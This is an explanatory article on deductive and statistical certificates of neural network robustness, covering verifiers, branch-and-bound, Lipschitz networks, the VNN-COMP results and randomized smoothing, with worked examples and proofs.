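# Deductive and statistical certificates of neural network robustness

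## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that small changes to an input will not change a neural network's output. The network is usually an image classifier, which takes an image, stored as a long list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score.

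In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to two independent findings. Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by slightly altering its input. Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The alteration can be too small to see or hear. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the label, so a network can look stable in ordinary use even when a tiny, well-chosen alteration would change its output.

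The obvious way to test a network's robustness is to attack it by searching, usually with a form of gradient descent, for a nearby input with a different label. A successful search proves that the network is not robust around the original input, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the label change. A failed search shows only that, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, "a specific attack was unable to find any" such input. Defences that held against the known attacks have repeatedly been broken by stronger attacks or by better-tuned versions of the old ones. Testing every nearby image is also infeasible. Even if each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 grey image can only go up one brightness step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^50,176 possible images, a number with about 24,000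 digits.

The property that a certificate is meant to establish is local robustness. Write f for the classifier, x for one given input and r for a distance. Then f is locally robust at x, to radius r, if

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r, f(x') = f(x).

The inputs x' that satisfy the condition make up the ball of radius r around x. The definition applies to one input at a time, so a certificate for one photograph does not cover another. It also requires only that the label be stable, not that it be correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. A classifier that returned "cat" for every input would be locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a certificate guarantees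 the same label out to a chosen radius.

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a distance, and the choice of distance decides which changes count as small. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. Suppose brightness in the grey image runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 then allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, from black to white, or, on the figures Cohen and colleagues give, about 80 steps in ten pixels, 25 in a hundred, or 8 in a thousand. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a change of 8 steps in all 50,176 pixels at once, an ℓ2 distance of about 7, but does not allow even one pixel to change from black to white. Neither of these balls contains the other, so a certificate for one does not cover all of the other. The choice of distance tends to follow the method.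 *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses ℓ∞, in line with other work on verification, while the Gaussian smoothing of Cohen and colleagues produces ℓ2 balls.

Every input has a true distance to the nearest point with a different label, which is not known in advance. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, describe attacks and proofs as bounding this distance from opposite sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the nearest adversarial example can be no farther away than the one the attack found. A proof gives a lower bound, such as the certified radius, which may be well below the true distance.

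### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes f, x and r and tries to settle whether f is locally robust there. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". In the terms of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. (Completeness normally carries the rider "given enough time", which for neural networks can be a great deal of time.)

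Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack search that returns "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is also complete, because it cannot find one where none exists. It is unsound because it can miss adversarial examples that do exist, which is why a failed attack does not prove robustness. Unsoundness is much worse for safety, since an unsound verifier can certify a fragile network as robust, while an incomplete one fails to certify some networks that are robust.

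Terminology varies between papers. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it supplies a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies soundness to both counterexamples and proofs, and defines completeness as producing one or the other in finite time for any network. Baluta and colleagues allow a verifier to return "No" where Szász and colleagues would have it return "unknown", so a "No" from an incomplete verifier is inconclusive.

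### Three statements under one name

So far, a certificate has meant a proof of local robustness, which is the statement (a) that f gives every input in the ball the same label. Such a certificate is deductive, meaning that a program derives it from the network's weights by a calculation that covers every input in the ball. In the simplest case, f has two labels and returns the sign of w·x + b, so no change with an ℓ2 length below |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ can alter the label. Deep networks need more complex calculations, but the conclusion has the same form.

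Cohen and colleagues instead certify a smoothed classifier g, which they build from a base classifier f. The label g(x) is the one f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise of a chosen strength is added to x, that is, the label c that maximises the probability of f(x + z) = c, where z is the noise. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly when f is a neural network, so a program estimates them by running f on many noisy copies of x. Statement (b) is then that, with probability at least 1 − α over the program's own random draws, if the program returns a label and a radius rather than abstaining, g returns that label everywhere in the ball of that radius around x. Cohen and colleagues mostly set the error level α at 0.001.

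Statement (c) is again about f. It says that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the ball change the label f assigns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a careful version in *ProCerDCL*. They fix a distribution, such as uniform draws from an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, and define the violation rate as the probability that a draw breaks the property. Their program returns YES to assert that the rate is at or below a tolerance chosen by the user, NO to assert that it exceeds the tolerance by more than a set margin, and NONE when the evidence supports neither. The chance of a false YES is at most δ, so δ plays the same role as α in smoothing. Li and colleagues built the program mainly to check whether compiling a network (translating it into faster code for particular hardware) changes its labels, but they also run it on robustness around single inputs.

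| Statement | Classifier | Inputs covered | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deductive certificate | f | every input in the ball | nowhere |
| (b) Smoothing certificate | g | every input in the ball | the program's samples (α) |
| (c) Bound on the violation rate | f | all but a fraction ε, under a stated distribution | the inputs (ε) and the program's samples (δ) |

A smoothing certificate covers g, not f, so it holds even if f changes its label very close to x. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers. The first has its nearest adversarial example far from x, but beyond that distance it assigns the wrong label to most of the ball. The second has an adversarial example close to x, in a thin sliver, and assigns the right label nearly everywhere else. The first does better on statement (a), but after smoothing it returns the wrong label at x, while the second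 returns the right one.

Whether a certificate covers every input in the ball or only a proportion of them is a separate question, which the word "statistical" tends to blur. Smoothing uses random samples, but its conclusion is about every input in the ball. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, therefore distinguishes it from probabilistic robustness, which is the proportion of the ball on which the label holds. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) makes a similar distinction between whether any adversarial perturbation exists and how many there are. The difference is enormous in high dimensions. If one in a thousand of the one-step variants of the grey image above can be adversarial, the number of adversarial examples allowed has about 24,000 digits. That may be acceptable when the concern is sensor noise, but an attacker needs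 only one adversarial example.

The α of a smoothing certificate is a probability over the program's random draws only. Once the program has drawn its samples, the claim about g is either true or false. A bound on the violation rate can involve two probabilities, ε over the inputs and δ over the program's draws, but it can also have an ε without a δ. Boetius and colleagues, for example, use deduction to compute lower and upper bounds on a network's violation probability that are "guaranteed to hold with absolute certainty", so their claim has no δ. They call verifiers that work from samples "probably sound". The label is helpful because Li and colleagues and Baluta and colleagues both call their own sampling programs sound, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict has a known limit.

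### What an unbroken run of passes shows

Smoothing certificates and bounds on the violation rate rely on the same calculation. If each sample passes independently with unknown probability q, the chance that all n samples pass is qⁿ. In an example from Li and colleagues, 1% of inputs violate the property, yet 100 draws will show no violation about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Finding no violations in 100 draws is therefore poor evidence that the rate is below 1%.

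Reversing this calculation gives a guarantee. For a chosen error level α, if q were below α^(1/n), all n samples would pass with probability below α. So a program that outputs "q is at least α^(1/n)" whenever all n samples pass will output a false statement in at most a fraction α of runs, whatever the value of q. This is a one-sided confidence bound, which limits q from below but not from above. When some samples fail, the same reasoning with the binomial distribution gives a smaller lower bound.

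For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the values Cohen and colleagues use, the floor is about 0.99993, or at most 7 failures in 100,000. With only 100 samples it would be 0.933. A floor of 0.99 requires 688 passes in a row and a floor of 0.999 requires 6,905, so each tenfold cut in the tolerated failure rate requires about ten times as many samples. The error level is much easier to improve. At 100,000 samples, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the floor only from 0.99993 to 0.99986. The user must fix n beforehand, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Li and colleagues warn that an ordinary bound loses its stated error level if the user keeps checking it and stops when it looks good, and their program uses bounds that allow for repeated checks.

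To certify a violation rate, we sample inputs from the ball and count a pass when the label is unchanged. The resulting lower bound on the pass rate is itself the certificate. For smoothing, we sample noisy copies of x and count a pass when f returns the leading label. A theorem about Gaussian noise then converts the lower bound into a radius for the smoothed classifier g. This theorem justifies the claim about every input in the ball. Sampling alone can't justify it, because even if all n samples pass, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1 for any finite n. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this limit of their own method in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where one violation shows that the property fails but finding none gives only a statistical estimate.

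Researchers disagree about which of these statements is worth having. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that only deduction is adequate where guarantees "must be absolute", and that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing in those cases. Cohen and colleagues consider smoothing good enough because the user can make the chance of error as small as desired and the method works with networks of any size. Webb and colleagues would instead measure the violation rate, because most applications can accept some risk and a verdict of "not robust" doesn't show how fragile the network is. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no existing certificate provides security, because an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate.

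## The case for requiring a deductive proof

The argument for requiring a deductive proof is that an attacker searches for a change that works, so a certificate protects against the attacker only if it excludes every counterexample. The attacker may want a car to misread a stop sign, or a scanner to pass a malicious program. Hu and colleagues apply this standard to randomized smoothing, and they name autonomous driving, medical imaging and malware classification as uses where a failure can have severe consequences. Smoothing does not meet the standard because it occasionally produces a false certificate, which its user cannot tell from a true one.

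The risk of a false certificate grows if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the error level is 0.001 and the program errs that often on some image. If the attacker submits the image 1,000 times and the program draws fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 63%. Rounding errors and bugs in the verifier aside, a valid deduction stays valid however often anyone repeats it. Defenders of smoothing reply that the user can make the error level tiny, which shifts the dispute to what that number means.

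Hu and colleagues also object to the amount of computation smoothing requires. A smoothing certificate requires running the network thousands to tens of thousands of times per image, so most published evaluations cover at most 1,000 test images. This objection is weaker than the first, since some deductive methods are even slower. The strength of the case for deduction therefore depends a good deal on the deductive method and on which networks it can handle.

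### ReLU units as case splits

Most verifiers exploit the simplicity of a network component called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, whose minimum over a simple region is easy to find.

Define the margin m(x') as the network's score for the original label minus its highest score for any other label. The label cannot change while m is positive, so a verifier needs to show that the minimum of m over the ball is above zero. Take a toy network with one input and two ReLUs, whose margin is

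m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2), for x between −1 and 1.

Two units with two states each give four activation patterns:

- If both are off, then x ≤ 0 and m = 0.5.
- If only the first is on, then 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 and m = 0.5 + x, which runs from 0.5 to 0.7.
- If both are on, then x ≥ 0.2 and m = 0.5 + x − (x − 0.2) = 0.7.
- The second cannot be on while the first is off, since that would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.2 at once.

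The minimum over the three feasible patterns is 0.5, which proves that the label is the same for every x in the range.

General-purpose solvers automate the same reasoning. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logical conditions mixed with arithmetic, looks for an input in the ball with m ≤ 0. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the result is a proof. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver minimises m directly, with a switch a for each ReLU that can only be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the output y must satisfy

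y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z, so the four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly.

Checking every activation pattern is impractical because the number of patterns can double with each unit. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 conceivable patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Solvers avoid listing them by ruling out large groups at once, which requires a way to bound the margin quickly without knowing the pattern.

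### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. It starts with the range of each input, computes the range of every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the second layer, and continues to the margin. In the toy network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3. This bound is correct, but it doesn't show whether the margin is always positive.

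Intervals don't capture how the units' outputs vary together. The figure of −0.3 combines the lowest output of the first unit, which requires x ≤ 0, with the highest output of the second, which requires x = 1, so no single input produces both.

Linear bound propagation keeps more of this information by trapping each unit's output between two straight lines. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(x − 0.2) never rises above the line 0.4x + 0.4, which joins its values at the two ends. ReLU(x) never falls below the line sx, for any slope s from 0 to 1. Putting the two lines into the margin gives

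m(x) ≥ 0.1 + (s − 0.4)x.

With s = 0 the bound falls to −0.3 at x = 1, no better than the intervals. With s = 1 it falls to −0.5 at x = −1. With s = 0.4 the x cancels and the bound is 0.1 everywhere, which proves that the margin is positive without splitting any cases. The true minimum is 0.5, but any positive lower bound is enough for a proof. Some verifiers therefore optimise the slopes. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent (the α in its name is unrelated to the error level of smoothing).

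The toy network also shows why "unknown" is not evidence of a fault. Its margin never drops below 0.5, yet a verifier that used only intervals would have to return "unknown", while one with well-chosen slopes would return "true". The answers differ only because of the bounds, so an engineer who rejected the network over the first answer would be rejecting a robust one.

### Branch-and-bound

Bounds are cheap but loose, and case splits are exact but numerous. Branch-and-bound joins them. Szász and colleagues describe the idea as dividing the problem repeatedly into simpler ones until inexpensive sound methods can prove each part. A typical run goes as follows:

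1. Bound the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, return "true".
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, return "false".
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by fixing one ReLU on in one half and off in the other.
4. Bound each half, discard any half with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest.

In the toy network, the program first splits on the state of the first ReLU. When that ReLU is off (x ≤ 0), the second must be off too, and m = 0.5. When it is on, the interval bound is still −0.3, so the program splits on the second ReLU. This leaves two pieces, from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 1, on which the margin is linear with minimums of 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. Plain intervals would still give −0.1 on the last piece because interval arithmetic does not cancel the x terms, but splitting that piece at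 x = 0.6 would raise the bound to 0.3 on both sides.

A ReLU network has a finite number of units, so the splitting must end, at worst when every unit is fixed and every piece is linear. The method is therefore complete, given enough time. In practice, most of the reduction in work comes from stable units, which need no split because their z keeps the same sign throughout the region. Tighter bounds reveal more stable units, and each split tightens the bounds further. Graphics processors can also bound many pieces at once. MILP-based verifiers also calculate bounds first to reduce the number of switches, as Szász and colleagues note.

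If the verifier runs out of time before settling every piece, it returns "unknown". A complete verifier can also find a radius as well as check a given one. Brau and colleagues point out that the user can bisect, trying one radius and then a larger or smaller one depending on the answer, though each try requires a full verification run.

### What verifiers can handle

Katz's group proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The same is true of many scheduling problems and logic puzzles, and a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification is infeasible in real time on networks of interesting size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown an exact method working on networks with more than about 100,000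 activations (unit outputs).

That limit no longer holds, as the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of instances, and an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost and capped each benchmark's time limits at six hours in total. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. For most instances nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the organisers accepted a claim of violation only if the tool supplied an input that broke the property. A tool that wrongly claimed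 a property held could therefore escape the penalty if no competitor found a counterexample.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of roughly 2,700 instances in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which adds a technique from logic solvers for learning from failed search branches, came second with 2,437. These totals somewhat overstate the tools' abilities, because 1,080 of the instances concern two small sentence classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks are more informative.

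| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
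| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The first row illustrates the progress. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, one could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has around 13.5 million ReLU units, far above the old limit, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance on it. But there were only 18 instances, and some allowed only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and more than a third of their instances remained open even though each pixel could change by only 1/255. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The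 75 open cases also come from a deliberately hard selection, because the benchmark's designers removed instances that a basic bound could prove or where a strong attack succeeded.

Verifiers can solve many instances that look hard, despite the problem's worst-case hardness. For one benchmark, Edoardo Manino turned 100 logical formulas, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each, into ReLU networks. Half of each network computes the formula, and the other half rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1, so the network has a counterexample precisely when some assignment makes the formula true. Translations of this kind link verification to the other NP-complete problems. Three tools answered all 100 correctly, while PyRAT, which came third overall, answered 59 correctly.

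The competition also includes cases where a verifier returned "unknown" even though the property held. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, PyRAT proved 61 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 100, so PyRAT failed to prove at least 39 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Another benchmark deliberately makes properties harder to prove without changing whether they hold. It uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable units. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 instances and PyRAT settled 77.

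The deductive view rests on the premise that counterexamples may be common where a competent search has found none, and the results of one entrant, SobolBox, support it. SobolBox samples the input region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns "true" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers, when Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, they accepted 413 of SobolBox's proofs and penalised 403 of its answers as wrong. They penalised none of α,β-CROWN's answers. These results do not count against smoothing, because smoothing gives a bound on its chance of error and SobolBox does not.

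Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one design, which runs linear bound propagation inside branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a later round in Lisbon that again used standard file formats and hardware.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

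A second line of work avoids the search by building networks that are easy to certify. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K·d. If a classifier with two labels decides by the sign of a score F(x), and F has Lipschitz constant K, the score cannot reach zero until the input has moved at least |F(x)|/K. That distance is therefore a certified radius, and computing it takes only the one run of the network that gives F(x).

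With more than two labels, the radius for ℓ2 changes is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·K. An input change of ℓ2 size d moves the whole list of scores by at most K·d in ℓ2 distance. Because one score can fall while another rises, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2·K·d.

It is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid K, and for a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For ordinary networks this product tends to be far too large. It is too large even for the two-layer toy network. Each layer can stretch a vector by √2, so the product is 2, and at x = 0, where the margin is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.25. The steepest slope of m is actually 1, which would give a radius of 0.5. But m is positive for every x, so the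 true distance to a different label is infinite. A Lipschitz certificate uses only the margin at one point and a bound on its slope that holds everywhere, so it has to allow for the margin falling steadily at that rate, even if it never falls.

Builders of Lipschitz networks avoid a loose product bound by making each layer's Lipschitz constant exactly 1, so the product is also 1 at any depth. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, has this property and also preserves the size of the differences between inputs. A network that shrank those differences could still satisfy the limit, but its margins would be tiny. Training therefore has to increase the margins while the architecture limits the constant.

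Hu and colleagues apply this approach to much larger networks in their LipNeXt architecture. Each block multiplies the image's features by orthogonal matrices, shifts some of them to neighbouring positions, and takes the absolute value of some of the results. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Shifting replaces convolution, the usual way of combining nearby pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that process each channel of features separately and wrap around at the image's edges, only shifts, with or without a change of sign, preserve every distance.

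Training was the main obstacle to building larger networks. An ordinary training step makes an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal, and earlier methods used a lot of computation to restore orthogonality at each step. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the matrix by another that is very close to a pure rotation. Because the steps in large networks are small, a few terms of a series approximate this rotation well, which requires at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

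Previous Lipschitz networks mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer, while LipNeXt has up to two billion. The results below are for LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data set | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
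| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value in an image to change by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values to change by one step each. At that radius on ImageNet, LipNeXt beats the best earlier Lipschitz network trained on the same kind of data by 3.6 percentage points of certified accuracy, but beats a version of that network trained with extra synthetic images by only half a point. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, from 14.2% to 22.4%. Larger networks seem to do better. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, though adding layers stopped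 helping at around 64.

These certificates are deductive, and they cover networks far larger than any that a branch-and-bound verifier has verified in VNN-COMP. But at radius 1, LipNeXt correctly labels and certifies fewer than one in four ImageNet photographs. The network may still be robust on some of the others.

### The price of certifiability

Most of the large networks with deductive certificates were designed or trained with certification in mind. LipNeXt, which was designed for it, can't use ordinary convolutions. It also avoids attention, the central operation of transformers, because nobody has a simple way to control attention's Lipschitz constant. Its accuracy falls when it is trained for a larger radius. Its designers trained a separate network for each of the two ImageNet radii, and the one for radius 1 labels 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the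 one trained for the smaller radius.

The VNN-COMP networks were adapted for verifiers in similar ways. The CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained with the same kind of linear bounds that verifiers later apply to them. The transformer benchmark uses networks cut to two or three layers, with one standard component swapped for another that is easier to verify, and they reach about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For an object-detection benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network. Another benchmark is based on a database index that normally chooses between several small networks. Verifiers had trouble with that step, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. VGG-16, a standard architecture, is the clearest exception, but its 18 instances provide little evidence about certifying large networks in general.

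Supporters of deduction accept this trade-off, and perhaps even want it. Brau and colleagues present Lipschitz networks as certifiable by design, meaning that the guarantee is a requirement from the start rather than a test at the end. It is reasonable to require this of someone building a classifier for a safety-critical system. The requirement is much less useful to someone who already has a large, accurate network and wants to know how robust it is, because a verifier may run for hours and return "unknown", and replacing the network with a certifiable one may sacrifice much of its accuracy.

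## The case for accepting randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify an existing large, accurate network without analysing its weights. It only requires running the network on many inputs, so it works with networks of any size and any kind of layer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that it even works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Its certificates can be false, but the user sets a limit on the probability of this.

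*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes smoothing as the most popular certified defence. The paper adds noise to the training set as well as to the input, which extends smoothing to attackers who tamper with the training data.

Lecuyer's group introduced smoothing as a provable defence and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Li's group then proved a larger certified radius from the same information. Both radii understated the smoothed classifier's robustness. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from that information, and most later work uses their theorem.

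### How a vote becomes a radius

The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input, so we can think of each copy as casting a vote. Every number in the image receives its own independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote, and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The theorem states that g returns the leading label at every point closer to x than

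R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With only two labels, we can set p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since Φ(1) is 0.841 and Φ(2) is 0.977, a vote of 84.1% certifies a radius of σ, and a vote of 97.7% certifies 2σ.

In the proof for two labels, A and B, we consider one attack at a time, which changes the image x by δ, a vector of length d. Noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. Given that f assigns label A to at least a share p_A of the first cloud, we need to find the smallest share of the second cloud to which it could assign label A.

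Imagine designing f to make that share as small as possible. The images labelled A must make up p_A of the first cloud, so the best choice is images that are rare in the second cloud compared with the first. At an image z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − d²) / 2σ²).

This ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. It is lowest for images far from x in the opposite direction. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and returns A for every image behind it and B for every image beyond it.

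This is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. It holds because any other set of images that makes up p_A of the first cloud must leave out part of the half-space behind the boundary and replace it with an equal share of the first cloud from beyond the boundary. Every image beyond the boundary has a higher ratio than every image behind it, so this exchange can only raise the set's share of the second cloud.

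The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. In the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a boundary with a share p_A of the first cloud behind it lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The centre of the second cloud is closer to this boundary by d, which leaves a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

of the second cloud behind it. This share is above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so A still wins the vote for every attack shorter than R. With more than two labels, the same argument uses one half-space for the leading label and another for the runner-up, and gives the full formula.

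The proof does not depend on the direction of the attack or on how f works, so the theorem covers every input in the ball by deduction. A program has to estimate only one number, p_A.

The proof also shows that smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz networks. When the input moves by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share falls by at most d/σ, so it behaves like a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Dividing the score by the constant gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius in the theorem. Smoothing gets its constant from the noise, so it doesn't need the restrictions on layers that give a Lipschitz network its constant.

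This is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. The half-space classifier from the proof gives A exactly the share p_A at x, and its smoothed version changes label just beyond R, so a larger radius would be wrong for that classifier. For other classifiers, R may be far smaller than the true radius. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets 54% of the vote, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But B's share is largest at x = 0, because moving x in either direction shifts the noise away from B's interval. So g returns A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

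### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues' certification program, CERTIFY, works as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and pick the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate p_A, a lower confidence bound on the label's true vote share, using a method that errs with probability at most α.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

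The second batch has to be fresh because the label that led the first batch may have led by chance, and counting those votes again would inflate the bound. Picking the wrong label in step 1 usually leads only to an abstention. A label that is not the true leader has at most half of the true vote, so step 3 has at most an α chance of putting its lower bound above one half.

CERTIFY sets the runner-up's share, p_B, to 1 − p_A instead of estimating it separately. This is the worst case, in which all the other votes go to one rival, and it can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. If the leader has 60% of the votes and the best of many rivals has 10%, then at σ = 0.5 the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the simplified one gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes the leader loses tend to go mostly to a single rival, in which case the simplification reduces the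 radius only slightly.

Suppose that the classifier assigns the chosen label to 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The lower confidence bound p_A is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.145. If we knew that the label's true share was exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.163, so having to estimate the share reduces the radius by less than 2%. With 1,000 draws and the same 99% share, the bound would fall to about 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99.

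Hu and colleagues object that lowering the error level α would require significantly more noisy images. In the example, however, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 99,000 votes lowers the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changes little as α varies.

### Running the smoothed classifier

Because a smoothing certificate covers g and not f, supporters of smoothing propose deploying g in place of f. However, nobody can run g exactly. Brau and colleagues consider this a drawback of the method, because g is not an explicit function and every answer takes a lot of computation.

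Cohen and colleagues address this with a second program, PREDICT, which runs f on a modest number of noisy copies of x and compares the two most common labels. PREDICT returns the leading label if a fair coin would be unlikely to produce such an uneven split, and abstains otherwise. The threshold is set so that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. With two labels and α = 0.001, the leading label must win at least 67 of 100 draws, or about 52% of 10,000.

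On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the results were:

| Draws | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
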